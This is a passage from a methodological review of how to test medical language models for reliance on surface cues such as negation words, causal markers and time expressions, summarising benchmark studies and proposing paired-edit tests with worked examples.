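Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the invented test, a question's difference is 1 if only the cue edit flips the answer, −1 if only the paraphrase does, and 0 otherwise. For time expressions, $s$ is 0.34, so a test with 480 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. With 100 questions, the number in the MedPerturb reanalysis, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be 9.5 points. Reliably detecting a difference of one point would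 take about 9,000 questions.

Repeating the same questions doesn't make up for having too few of them. Part of Young and Matthews' study used only six patient cases. The smallest p-value their case-level test could produce was 2/64, or 0.031, when all six cases shifted in the same direction, however many times the model answered each case. Because they compared seven patient identities with a white man, significance required a p-value of about 0.007, so no result from those cases could have been significant.

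The threshold is stricter because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. With 120 independent tests and no real effects, about six would have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests in a group. Yang and colleagues used groups of 12, which gives their threshold of 0.004, and a tester with five cue categories would use 0.01. With very many tests, researchers commonly limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead. Young and Matthews did this for 1,386 comparisons, and none remained significant, although about 69 would have fallen below 0.05 by chance.

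The models' pain ratings differed so little between patients that the study could rule out a gap of more than one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid decisions, the study with six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. A cue test that finds no effect should therefore report its confidence interval, so that readers can see how large an effect is still possible.

### Whether a paraphrase is the right control

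Yang and colleagues accept that a paraphrase is only one possible control and that another might give a different result. They compare the choice to choosing a control condition in any experiment, and say it depends on the text and the task. They prefer matched paraphrases because researchers can reword any prompt and keep the amount of editing equal, but their main argument is that researchers should compare an edit with some control.

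That is a reasonable argument for using a control, but it doesn't show which control to rely on when they give different results, as they did for the colorful edit. Testers should choose the main control before seeing the results and report the others alongside it.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident. In a patient description, a small change in wording can affect emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. Yang and colleagues point out that such changes flip more answers in the control, which makes a real cue effect harder to detect. Clinicians could check a sample of the paraphrases to estimate how often the meaning changes.

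A paraphrase is also a better control when it is in the same sentence as the cue. In the MedQA experiment, the paraphrase could be in any sentence, including one irrelevant to the diagnosis. If a test deletes "not" from the belquor abstract's sentence about bleeding, a better control is to replace "common" with "frequent" in that sentence. Rewording the sentence about hospital stays would probably change fewer answers about bleeding, so the model would seem to rely on "not" more than it does.

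## Testing negation cues

A model can get negation wrong by overlooking a "not" that should change its answer, or by leaning toward "no" whenever "not" appears, whatever the word applies to. Deleting "not" from the belquor abstract's sentence about bleeding tests only whether a model overlooks the word, so the table gives a separate pair of sentences for each failure.

| Failure | Original sentence | Edited sentence | Correct answer |
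|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking "not" | Serious bleeding was not more common with belquor than with placebo. | Serious bleeding was more common with belquor than with placebo. | Changes from "no" to "yes" (was bleeding more common?) |
| Treating "not" as a sign of "no" | Belquor reduced the rate of atrial fibrillation by 12 percentage points. | Belquor did not eliminate atrial fibrillation but reduced its rate by 12 percentage points. | Stays "yes" (does belquor reduce atrial fibrillation?) |

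A model that treats "not" as a sign of "no" changes its answer about atrial fibrillation from "yes" to "no". Since the second edit adds several words, the tester should also try "Belquor left some atrial fibrillation but reduced its rate by 12 percentage points", which has the same meaning but doesn't contain "not".

### Repeating an answer under negation

The largest recent test of overlooked negation, by Yoon and colleagues, drew its prompts from six general-domain benchmarks and included no medical questions. Two benchmarks covered facts, two logical reasoning and two questions about images. The researchers paired prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city is a good answer. For each model, they took the questions it had answered correctly and counted how often negation changed the answer.

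| Model | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right type, such as a city |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.9% | 87.2% |

A perfect model would change its answer every time. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The averages for OLMo and Llama cover only four benchmarks because these models can't process images. On SynthWorlds, one of the reasoning benchmarks, no model changed more than 43% of its answers.

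Under negation, the six open models repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident in them, although knowing the right answer should make it easier to avoid. Negation weakens a model's internal support for the original answer, but the effect can be too small to change the answer when that support is strong. Models also tend to favor one answer under negation, which leads to errors when that is the answer they should avoid. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 34.2% of these cases, compared with 53.2% of the others.

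A high rate of changed answers doesn't prove that a model handles negation well. When Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on negated questions with a standard method, that rate rose from 58.1% to 96.8% on one of the factual benchmarks. But the share of its answers that were the most common answer for their category also rose, from 9% to about 92%. The model seems to have learned to give a common answer whenever a question was negated.

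These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would overlook "not" in an abstract. Questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are rare, so a model might take "not" for a mistake. "The drug did not reduce deaths" is an ordinary sentence, and Windisch found that three recent models followed reversed trial abstracts at least 95% of the time. The link with confidence is more likely to hold in medicine, for example when an abstract reports that a well-known treatment did not work.

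### Training labels based on "not"

PubMedQA's 211,300 artificial questions could teach a model to treat "not" as a sign of "no". Jin and colleagues made them from papers whose titles are statements. A program turned each title into a question and labeled it "no" if the title's verb was negated and "yes" otherwise. For example, the statement that liver grafts from selected older donors "do not have" significantly more of a certain injury became the question of whether they do, labeled "no". Of the labels, 92.8% are "yes", 7.2% are "no" and none are "maybe".

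The question no longer contains "not", but the abstract often does, because it usually repeats the paper's main finding. A model trained on these questions could therefore learn to answer "no" when a negation appears near words from the question. This rule often works, but it fails on a question like "Is belquor safe?" if the abstract reports that the drug did not increase bleeding.

BioBERT, a biomedical model from 2019, reached a macro-F1 of 93.2 out of 100 on the artificial questions when it was given the papers' conclusions. Always answering "yes" would score 48.1. After further training on expert-labeled questions, it scored 63.5 on questions of that kind, even with the conclusions, compared with 84.2 for a person. A model that relied on negation would be expected to show this gap, but BioBERT had also been trained on very few examples of "maybe". Jin and colleagues did not test whether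 BioBERT relied on negations by removing them.

The artificial questions were still useful for training. Training on them first raised BioBERT's accuracy on the expert-labeled test questions from 57.0% to 66.9% when the model was not given the conclusions. Developers who use them should therefore test the finished model with both kinds of edit.

### Negation in MedNLI

Doctors accidentally produced a similar pattern in MedNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, where a model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. For each text, taken from an intensive care patient's notes, a doctor wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that a simple program reached an F1 of 61.9 out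 of 100 without seeing the patient's text, whereas guessing would give 33.3.

Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, got a similar score of 62.6 and looked for the words responsible. They used pointwise mutual information, a measure that *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) had applied to general-domain datasets:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

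Here $p(w, c)$ is the share of statements that contain word $w$ and have label $c$, $p(w)$ is the share that contain the word, and $p(c)$ is the share with the label. Suppose "normal" appears in 2% of statements, and three quarters of these are contradictions. Since a third of all statements are contradictions, the PMI is log₂(0.015 / (0.02 × 0.333)) = 1.17. A word with no connection to the label would have a PMI of 0.

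The phrases most typical of contradictions included "no treatment", "no history of cancer" and "normal heart rhythm". Intensive care patients are seriously ill, so denying a problem or describing them as healthy is an easy way to write something false about them. Herlihy and Rudinger call this the "everything is fine" heuristic, and 83.8% of the pairs that fit it were contradictions. Each phrase is rare, so a model would need to learn many of them.

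The two researchers also used an automatic filter to select a harder part of the dataset. On that part, the simple program's score without the patient's text fell from 63% to 40%, close to the 37% for always giving the most common label. These results show what a model could learn from MedNLI, but not that a current model relies on it. The simple program scored lower (51%) when it also received the patient's text, so it probably couldn't compare the text with the statement.

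### Altered statements about clinical trials

A 2024 competition tested whether systems adjusted their answers when statements about clinical trials changed. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, describe how systems read parts of breast cancer trial reports and judged whether a statement followed from the report or contradicted it. From 500 original test statements, the organizers made 5,000 altered ones with the help of ChatGPT. Some kept the meaning, such as replacing "14 days" with "2 weeks", while others contradicted the original, such as replacing it with "an entire year". The competition used two scores for the altered statements:

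$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|f(y_i) - f(x_i)| \qquad \text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - |f(y_i) - f(x_i)|\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is an original statement, $x_i$ is its altered version, and $f$ is 1 if the system judges that the statement follows and 0 otherwise. Faithfulness is the share of answers that changed among pairs whose correct labels differ and whose original statement the system judged correctly. Consistency is the share of answers that stayed the same among pairs with the same correct label, even if those answers were wrong.

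The best systems reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on the original statements. GPT-4, without extra training, scored 0.78, with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.78. But most of the faithfulness test consists of statements rewritten as contradictions, so it mostly rewards changing the answer to "contradiction". A system that answered "contradiction" too readily whenever the wording changed would also score higher on faithfulness than on consistency, as most of the leading systems did.

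The scores are weak evidence about negation in particular, because many contradictions, like the one about the entire year, contain no negation cue. The systems are also more than two years old.

### Searching for studies that contradict a claim

A search program has to find a contradictory study before a model can read it. In 2025, TREC, an annual competition for search systems, asked entrants to find up to three PubMed abstracts that contradicted a sentence from a medical answer. In *Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen*, Sahoo and colleagues first compared five designs on 188 claims from SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts.

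Some of the designs matched words, and others used dense search, which compares numerical representations of meaning. Two also used a filter that kept only sentences with one of 23 negation patterns based on NegEx. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct abstract always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Search method | Contradicting abstracts | Supporting abstracts |
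|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.109 | 0.927 |
| Word matching and dense search | 0.385 | 0.859 |
| Dense search with 25 negated queries | 0.023 | 0.988 |
| Dense search with negation filter | 0.766 | 0.786 |
| Word matching with negation filter | 0.750 | 0.810 |

In Sahoo and colleagues' tests, the filter appears to have mattered more for contradictions than the choice of search method. Word matching scored only 0.109 on contradictions without the filter, and dense search did slightly better than word matching with it. Sahoo and colleagues argue, however, that word matching preserves negation that dense search loses. They chose word matching for the competition because it had the best overall score and needed little enough computation to run on PubMed's 30 million abstracts.

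The filter also discards contradictions that have no negation cue. If the claim is that belquor reduces atrial fibrillation, the filter would discard a sentence reporting that the drug increased the condition. A classifier trained on MedNLI then decided which of the remaining sentences contradicted the claim. It may also have learned from that dataset to associate negation with contradiction.

In the competition, the system's F1 for contradictions was 8.57 out of 100, as scored by an automatic judge. This placed it second among the teams, behind a best score of 15.67. Human assessors, using a strict standard, accepted only 5% of the contradictions the system found. PubMed has thousands of times more abstracts than SciFact, so the results on SciFact were a poor guide to performance on PubMed.

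### Negated findings in patient cases

Patient cases are harder to test than abstracts because negating a finding often leaves the diagnosis unchanged. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA and PubMedQA, by negating a finding, reversing its severity or changing the patient's age or sex. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, an average of 72.9% of these edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer.

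Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the 72.9% figure doesn't mean that the answers were wrong. That figure also combines negation with the other edits. To test negation, clinicians should first choose findings whose presence or absence decides the answer.

Negated findings may be uncommon in MedQA, so negation may have only a small overall effect on this dataset. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that chooses a diagnosis by counting how often it appears near the patient's findings in a large body of text. The program could ignore negated findings, treat them as present, or favor diagnoses that rarely appear with them. Its results on MedQA's diagnosis questions were almost the same in all three cases, largely because those questions contained few negated findings.

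Negations can also disappear before a system makes a diagnosis. *NSIDDx* (2026), which describes a diagnosis system for places with few medical resources, reports 26 cases in which the system recorded a denied symptom as present. For example, it recorded hemoptysis (coughing up blood) for a patient who had denied it. The error arose when the system matched the patient's symptoms to a standard list, so testers also need to check this step.

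A wrong "yes" may look like a misread negation but have another cause. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini correctly answered only 31.6% of questions based on written clinical guidelines when the answer was "no". One guideline states that dry needling "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain, but the model answered that it helps. They attribute such errors to a bias toward "yes" when the text contains complicated negative wording.

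But the model probably never saw that wording. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Chen (2025) say the basic test used only the question. The bias toward "yes" is also doubtful. GPT-4o-mini's "yes" answers to guideline questions were right 94% of the time, so only about 350 of them were wrong. It got about 990 of the "no" questions wrong, so most of those wrong answers must have been something else, presumably "no evidence".

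Models that read images as well as text also have trouble with negation. *NAST* (2026) tested seven medical models on pairs of questions with the same clinical meaning, one negated and one not, and all seven did worse on the negated questions. In *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered only 2.17% of one set of chest X-ray questions about absent findings. This is worse than guessing, so difficulty reading the images can't fully explain it. The study attributes the errors to a tendency to choose negated answer options.

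### "Not", "without" and "un-"

Most negation tests use "not", but medical writing also negates with prefixes, as in "afebrile" and "unremarkable". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, divided 214 cues into 167 affixal cues (words with a negative prefix or suffix), 36 other single words and 11 phrases, such as "no longer". They tested small models on CondaQA, a set of general-domain questions about passages that contain negation. The table shows accuracy by the type of cue in the passage.

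| Model | Affix | Single word | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.0% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.3% | 57.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.0% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 60.5% | 67.5% |

Affixes were the hardest type for every model here except BERT. Tan and Blanco conclude that models generally do best with single words, but both Llama models did better with phrases. Each column covers different questions, so some of the differences may come from the questions rather than the cues. The table groups "not" and "without" together as single words, so it can't show which is harder.

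Tan and Blanco then gave the models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 68.0% when the training used affixes as cues and to 65.2% when it used single words. They credit the gains to learning about negation, and report that similar training without negation made models worse. The other models in the table did get worse, but RoBERTa rose to 63.9% without negation, so about 10 of the 14 points it gained with affixes may have had another cause. When both types had the same number of cues and examples, RoBERTa scored almost the same with affixes (66.4%) as with single words (66.1%).

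For a direct comparison of the three forms, a tester can state one finding in three ways and ask each time whether there were complications:

| Cue | Original sentence | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| not | The recovery was not complicated. | The recovery was complicated. |
| without | The patient recovered without complications. | The patient recovered with complications. |
| un- | The recovery was uncomplicated. | The recovery was complicated. |

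The correct answer changes from "no" to "yes" in every row. If a model misses the change only in the last row, it has trouble with the prefix, not the medical content. The tester should choose the prefixed words from a dictionary, because a program that searched for the prefix "a-" would also find words like "attention".

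## Testing causal wording

Deleting "not" usually reverses what a sentence reports, but replacing "reduced" with "was associated with a lower" may not change a careful reader's answer. Whether a drug caused a result depends on how the researchers ran the study. A tester who expects the new wording to change the answer may therefore count a correct answer as an error.

Causal tests can change the marker (a word or phrase such as "causes" or "reduced"), the names of the cause and effect, or the facts that justify the claim. The belquor abstract can be used for all three if the tester adds that the reduction in atrial fibrillation was statistically significant and that a computer randomly assigned adults to belquor or placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a significant difference between them is probably due to the drug. The tester asks the model, "Does this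 study show that belquor reduces atrial fibrillation?"

| What changes | Original | Edited | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Belquor reduced the rate of atrial fibrillation. | Belquor was associated with a lower rate of atrial fibrillation. | Stays "yes" |
| Names | Belquor reduced the rate of atrial fibrillation. | X1 reduced the rate of X2. (The question changes too.) | Stays "yes" |
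| Study facts | A computer assigned adults to belquor or placebo at random. | Doctors gave belquor to the healthier adults and placebo to the others. | Changes to "no" |

The question "According to the abstract, does belquor reduce atrial fibrillation?" would be a poor one here because the last version still contains the sentence "Belquor reduced the rate of atrial fibrillation". Answering "yes" would therefore accurately report the abstract's claim.

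The best test uses all four combinations of marker and study design. A model that relies on the marker answers "yes" whenever the text contains "reduced", and one that relies on the study design answers "yes" whenever the assignment was random. Both would answer "yes" to the original and "no" to a version with both changed, so those two versions alone can't distinguish the models.

### Sentences with and without a marker

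The 2026 benchmark *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* tests whether 13 open models can recognize when a text states a causal link as a fact. The texts come from 12 datasets, some of them biomedical. The table shows the results for the model with the best average, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper's appendix, which tests several prompts on smaller sets of texts, and uses only the results for the plainest prompt.

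| Type of text | Causal example | Accuracy | Non-causal texts labeled causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, one sentence | The fracture was caused by the fall. | 47.7% | 227 of 347 (65%) |
| No marker, one sentence | Smoking damages the lungs. | 66.0% | 73 of 222 (33%) |
| Marker, across sentences | A sedative was given. As a result, the patient slept. | 50.6% | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| No marker, across sentences | The patient has an infection. His temperature rose. | 34.0% | 7 of 22 (32%) |

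The paper describes single sentences with a marker as the easiest type, but in its table, 12 of the 13 models were more accurate on single sentences without one. Across sentences, 12 of the 13 were more accurate with a marker. The appendix results match the table for single sentences but not for longer texts, where the best model scored 73% with a marker and 81% without. The 81% is based on only 43 texts.

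In the sets with markers, the non-causal texts contain markers too, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown." The model recognized about 90% or more of the causal texts in every set, but markers made it about twice as likely to label a non-causal text as causal within a sentence and 2.5 times as likely across sentences. This would be expected if the model treats the word "cause" as a sign of causation.

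Some of these false positives may reflect a strict definition of causal wording. The annotators labeled reported claims as non-causal, including a sentence in which Al Gore claims that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming. The plainest prompt did mention this rule, so the model could have applied it. Other labels are doubtful. In one biomedical example, certain warning signs in patients with headaches "strongly predicted" disease inside the skull. The annotators labeled this causal, although a warning sign doesn't cause the disease it reveals.

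The sentences with and without markers also differ in source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the markers. Of the 1,198 single sentences with markers that the paper lists for this task, 1,100 came from CauseNet, a general collection, and only 20 from a medical one. The sentences without markers came from a wider range of sources, with 269 from the medical collection. Editing the marker within the same sentence would avoid this problem.

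Models can also recognize causal links without any marker. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a classifier read the internal state of Qwen-14B on a set of prompts without causal words. It accepted every causal link that the evidence supported (95% confidence interval 84% to 100%). The model's yes/no answers often failed to reflect this, so a marker edit could change the model's internal state even when the answer stays the same.

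### Replacing names with placeholders

A model may know that smoking causes cancer without using the text. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested for this with CLadder, a program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. The questions give probabilities and usually describe what affects what. Yu and Zhou replaced the names with placeholders, such as X1 for "smoking" and X2 for "cancer", and kept the numbers and causal words. The table shows the average accuracy of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

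| Type of question | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Observational (how common is something, or what tends to occur with it?) | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Interventional (what happens if someone changes one thing?) | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise?) | 56.0% | 53.4% |

Placeholders lowered the models' accuracy on interventional questions by 7.6 percentage points, and that of nine larger open models by 6.7 points. Yu and Zhou argue that placeholders don't simply make questions harder to read, because accuracy on observational questions did not fall. But the models scored 50.8% on those questions with the original names, about the same as guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The same problem affects a second check, in which placeholders made no difference to accuracy on questions that already used invented words. Three of the five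 models were near chance on those questions, and the other two gave the same answer almost every time.

The loss was larger for some familiar topics. On interventional questions, it averaged 21.3 points for vaccines, 16.7 for obesity and 12.1 for smoking, while accuracy on questions about water rose by 8.8 points. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models had relied on what they already knew about the familiar topics. The pattern is not entirely clear, since accuracy fell by 18.5 points each on questions about candles and penguins, more than on those about obesity. The loss for vaccines also varied widely between models.

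One of their examples shows how a model can get the right answer from the names alone. Among patients without a drug treatment, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. With the treatment, the figures are 76% and 8%. The question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "no" with 98.8% confidence, but anyone who knows that sisters don't affect cholesterol could do so without the figures. When placeholders replaced the names, the model answered "yes" with 54.7% confidence.

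The edit also damaged the grammar. The program replaced "having" instead of "sister", so the new question began "Will X3 a sister increase". This may explain some of the lost confidence. A tester who replaces names in an abstract should replace whole noun phrases and read a sample of the results.

Yu and Zhou report even larger losses on two tests of everyday reasoning, CRASS and e-CARE. The nine larger models' scores fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS. These losses don't show that the models had been taking a shortcut, because the questions don't supply the probabilities or causal links needed for the answer, and the edit replaced every noun in the question and the options. A person would also struggle to say what would have happened if X1 had not met X2.

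The effect of names may be small in recent models that reason before answering. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning on several versions of CLadder. The model scored 94.1% on questions with invented words, 95.2% on questions that contradict common sense and 94.7% on a newly generated set with ordinary names. Yu and Zhou mostly required an immediate one-word answer, but they also tested DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model. Placeholders lowered its CLadder score by only 3.2 points, although about 20% of its answers were unusable.

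Names can also mislead a model by resembling each other. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether models could tell when one statement explains another, and found that they were more likely to report an explanation when the statements shared vocabulary or concepts. Larger models recognized more of the true explanations but also accepted more false ones with similar wording. A name edit should therefore replace a repeated term throughout the question and the evidence, so that the overlap between them stays the same.

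### Removing the facts from causal puzzles

If a model reasons from the facts it is given, it should do much worse without them. To test this, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions. When they removed the background conditions or the description of what affects what, or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

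The researchers also showed that CLadder's questions contain patterns that make reasoning unnecessary. For example, a question might state that an alarm rings on 42% of days when people don't drink coffee and 66% of days when they do, then ask whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Most questions of this kind can be answered correctly by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Questions about collider bias (a misleading link that appears when a study selects people by something that two other things both affect) are even easier, because the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does not.

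A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learned such patterns from features like the question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contained words such as "increase" and "not". It reached 87% accuracy without any representation of cause and effect. Clarke and colleagues conclude that leading models most likely use similar patterns, which they may have learned from copies of CLadder in their training data.

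The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% overall. On one type of counterfactual question, it scored 94.0% while the random forest scored 48.6%, so the random forest's patterns can't explain GPT-5.5's score on those questions. There may be subtler patterns, though, since even a 3-billion-parameter model exceeded 94% overall after training on 16,000 CLadder questions.

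The small loss after removing the causal description is also less surprising given that about a quarter of the questions ask only for an overall probability or a correlation, neither of which requires knowing what causes what.

On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, none of the commercial models scored above 52.2%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems. However, their random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the two tests must share some surface patterns. If the leading models had been using those patterns on CLadder, they should have done better on CounterBench. The researchers acknowledge that the models don't seem to rely on the same features as the random forest.

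### What CLadder can show about medicine

In the study, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on one question from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical question with different names, the model was right 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several words raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

Both were marginal queries, which ask how likely something is overall:

$$P(Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) + P(Y \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)$$

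Suppose 20% of patients take a drug, and 80% of those who take it recover, compared with 45% of those who don't. The overall chance of recovery is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.52, so recovery is more likely than not. The calculation is the same whether or not the drug causes recovery. The "hard-working" result therefore shows that an irrelevant word can disrupt a model's arithmetic or reading, but it isn't evidence about causal wording. Deleting a word might also matter much less when reasoning is on, since GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on marginal queries without reasoning and 99.1% with it.

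A more basic difference between CLadder and medical evidence is that CLadder's questions usually state which things affect which, and a program calculates the answer. A medical abstract rarely states the causal links, so the reader has to judge from the study design whether a claim is justified. Kunle-John and colleagues point out that abstracts also mix causal claims with language about associations, evidence and methods. A random forest's 87% on CLadder is not evidence of how well surface patterns would work on PubMedQA, which has different ones.

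The method is still useful. A tester can remove the random assignment from an abstract, as in the belquor example, and see whether the model stops treating the result as proof of an effect. The baseline should be a simple classifier trained on the same dataset, as Clarke and colleagues recommend.

### Overstated trial abstracts

Trial reports sometimes describe a treatment as more effective than the results justify, a practice known as spin. For example, an abstract might stress a favorable secondary result when the main result was not statistically significant. Researchers can use such abstracts to test whether a model's answers depend on the description of a result or on the result itself.

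In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant difference in its main outcomes. One abstract in each pair overstated the treatment's benefit, and the other was a neutral version of similar length that researchers had written for an earlier study of human experts. Both versions used names such as "treatment A", so the models could not easily recognize the drug. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

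On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher after reading the overstated abstract. The human experts in the earlier study rated it 0.71 points higher, and every model showed a larger shift than the experts did.

When asked to look for spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet even the models that were good at recognizing spin were more affected by it than the experts were. Telling the models which abstracts contained spin reduced the average shift from 3.38 to 1.94 points. Asking them to look for spin first and then rate the treatment reduced it to 1.14.

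These ratings don't isolate the effect of wording, because the neutral versions also change some of the facts. In a breast cancer trial, the overstated abstract describes treatment A as "as effective as" treatment B, and the neutral one describes it as "not more effective". The neutral version also adds death rates and omits a set of results that slightly favored treatment A. In another pair, the overstated abstract gives a significant result for some of the women in the trial, while the neutral one gives the nonsignificant result for all of them. GPT-4o mini rated the treatment 7 after the overstated abstract and 3 after the neutral one. A purer test of wording would keep every number and change only the sentences that interpret the numbers.

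A high rating can also be reasonable. If treatment B is effective and treatment A works equally well, patients could benefit from A even though it is no better than B. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the neutral version was rated too low. But the experts faced the same ambiguity and their ratings shifted much less, so the models seem to give more weight than the experts do to how an abstract presents its results.

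Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The shift was smaller, at 1.99 points, and there were no human ratings for comparison. As before, telling the models which abstracts contained spin reduced the shift, this time to 1.05 points. Giving each model its own judgment about spin had no effect, probably because the models recognized spin less reliably in this set, with an average accuracy of 60%. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be less affected.

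Summaries can also preserve or add overstatement. When the models in the main experiment rewrote the abstracts in plain language, three models that judged the results still gave higher ratings to summaries of overstated abstracts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared language models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries written by people. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the language models' summaries. If a question-answering system summarizes papers before it answers, the tester should make the edits in the original paper and check whether they remain in the summary.

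### Causal claims without an abstract

Some questions ask about a medical cause without supplying evidence, so the model has to rely on stored knowledge or a search. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, gave eight models 17 hypotheses such as "diabetes causes renal disease". The hypotheses came from research on why patients with diabetes return to emergency rooms, and clinicians had judged 11 of the 17 to be supported. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" and cite three papers for each "yes".

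Accuracy across the eight models ranged from 53% to 82%. Always answering "yes" would score 65%, or 11 out of 17. Five models got 12 right, accepting all 11 supported hypotheses but rejecting only one of the six unsupported ones. Llama 4 Maverick did best, with 14 correct answers, but accepted three unsupported hypotheses.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It told each model to imagine being a researcher who is "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis", which suggests that the answer should be "yes". A neutral question might have produced more rejections. There were only six unsupported hypotheses, so one more rejection would raise a model's score on them by 17 percentage points.

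The models often cited papers that did not exist, even when their answers were right. The share of cited papers that existed ranged from none of 46 for Mistral to 28 of 48 (58%) for Gemini Pro. Of those 28 papers, 21 supported the hypothesis. Among the real papers that did not support the hypothesis, Ahmed and colleagues found at most three per model that reported only an association. The models therefore invented papers much more often than they cited an association as evidence of causation. These models were older, and some had no access to a search engine.

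The models did sometimes reason well about causes. Gemini Pro's explanation for rejecting one hypothesis included the possibility that people with high blood fat levels are vaccinated more often because they are older, have more illnesses and see doctors more. A tester could check whether a model applies the same reasoning to supplied evidence by giving it an abstract that reports this association, then replacing "was associated with" with "caused".

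## Testing time expressions and hedges

A cause has to come before its effect, so a time expression can rule out a causal claim even if the causal wording stays the same. If a rash appeared two days before a patient first took a drug, the drug did not cause it. Time expressions also indicate how long something lasted, how recent it is and whether it is still true. The table lists an edit for each of these uses, and one date change that should make no difference.

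| What changes | Original | Edited | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The rash appeared two days after her first dose of belquor. | The rash appeared two days before her first dose of belquor. | Could belquor have caused the rash? | Changes from "yes" to "no" |
| Duration | She has had a cough for three days. | She has had a cough for three months. | Has the cough lasted more than eight weeks? | Changes from "no" to "yes" |
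| Recency | His last tetanus shot was two years ago. | His last tetanus shot was twelve years ago. | Is he due for a booster, if adults need one every ten years? | Changes from "no" to "yes" |
| Current or past | She takes warfarin. | She took warfarin until last year. | Is she taking warfarin? | Changes from "yes" to "no" |
| Date of the study | The trial ran from 2015 to 2017. | The trial ran from 2016 to 2018. | Did belquor reduce atrial fibrillation? | Stays "yes" |

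A model can often guess the order of two events without reading "before" or "after", because writers tend to mention events in the order they happened. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a simple rule based on order of mention and a count of day numbers was right 65.1% of the time. A tester can check for this shortcut by comparing "She had a fever and then a rash" with "She had a rash after a fever", which reverses the order of mention but not the order of events.

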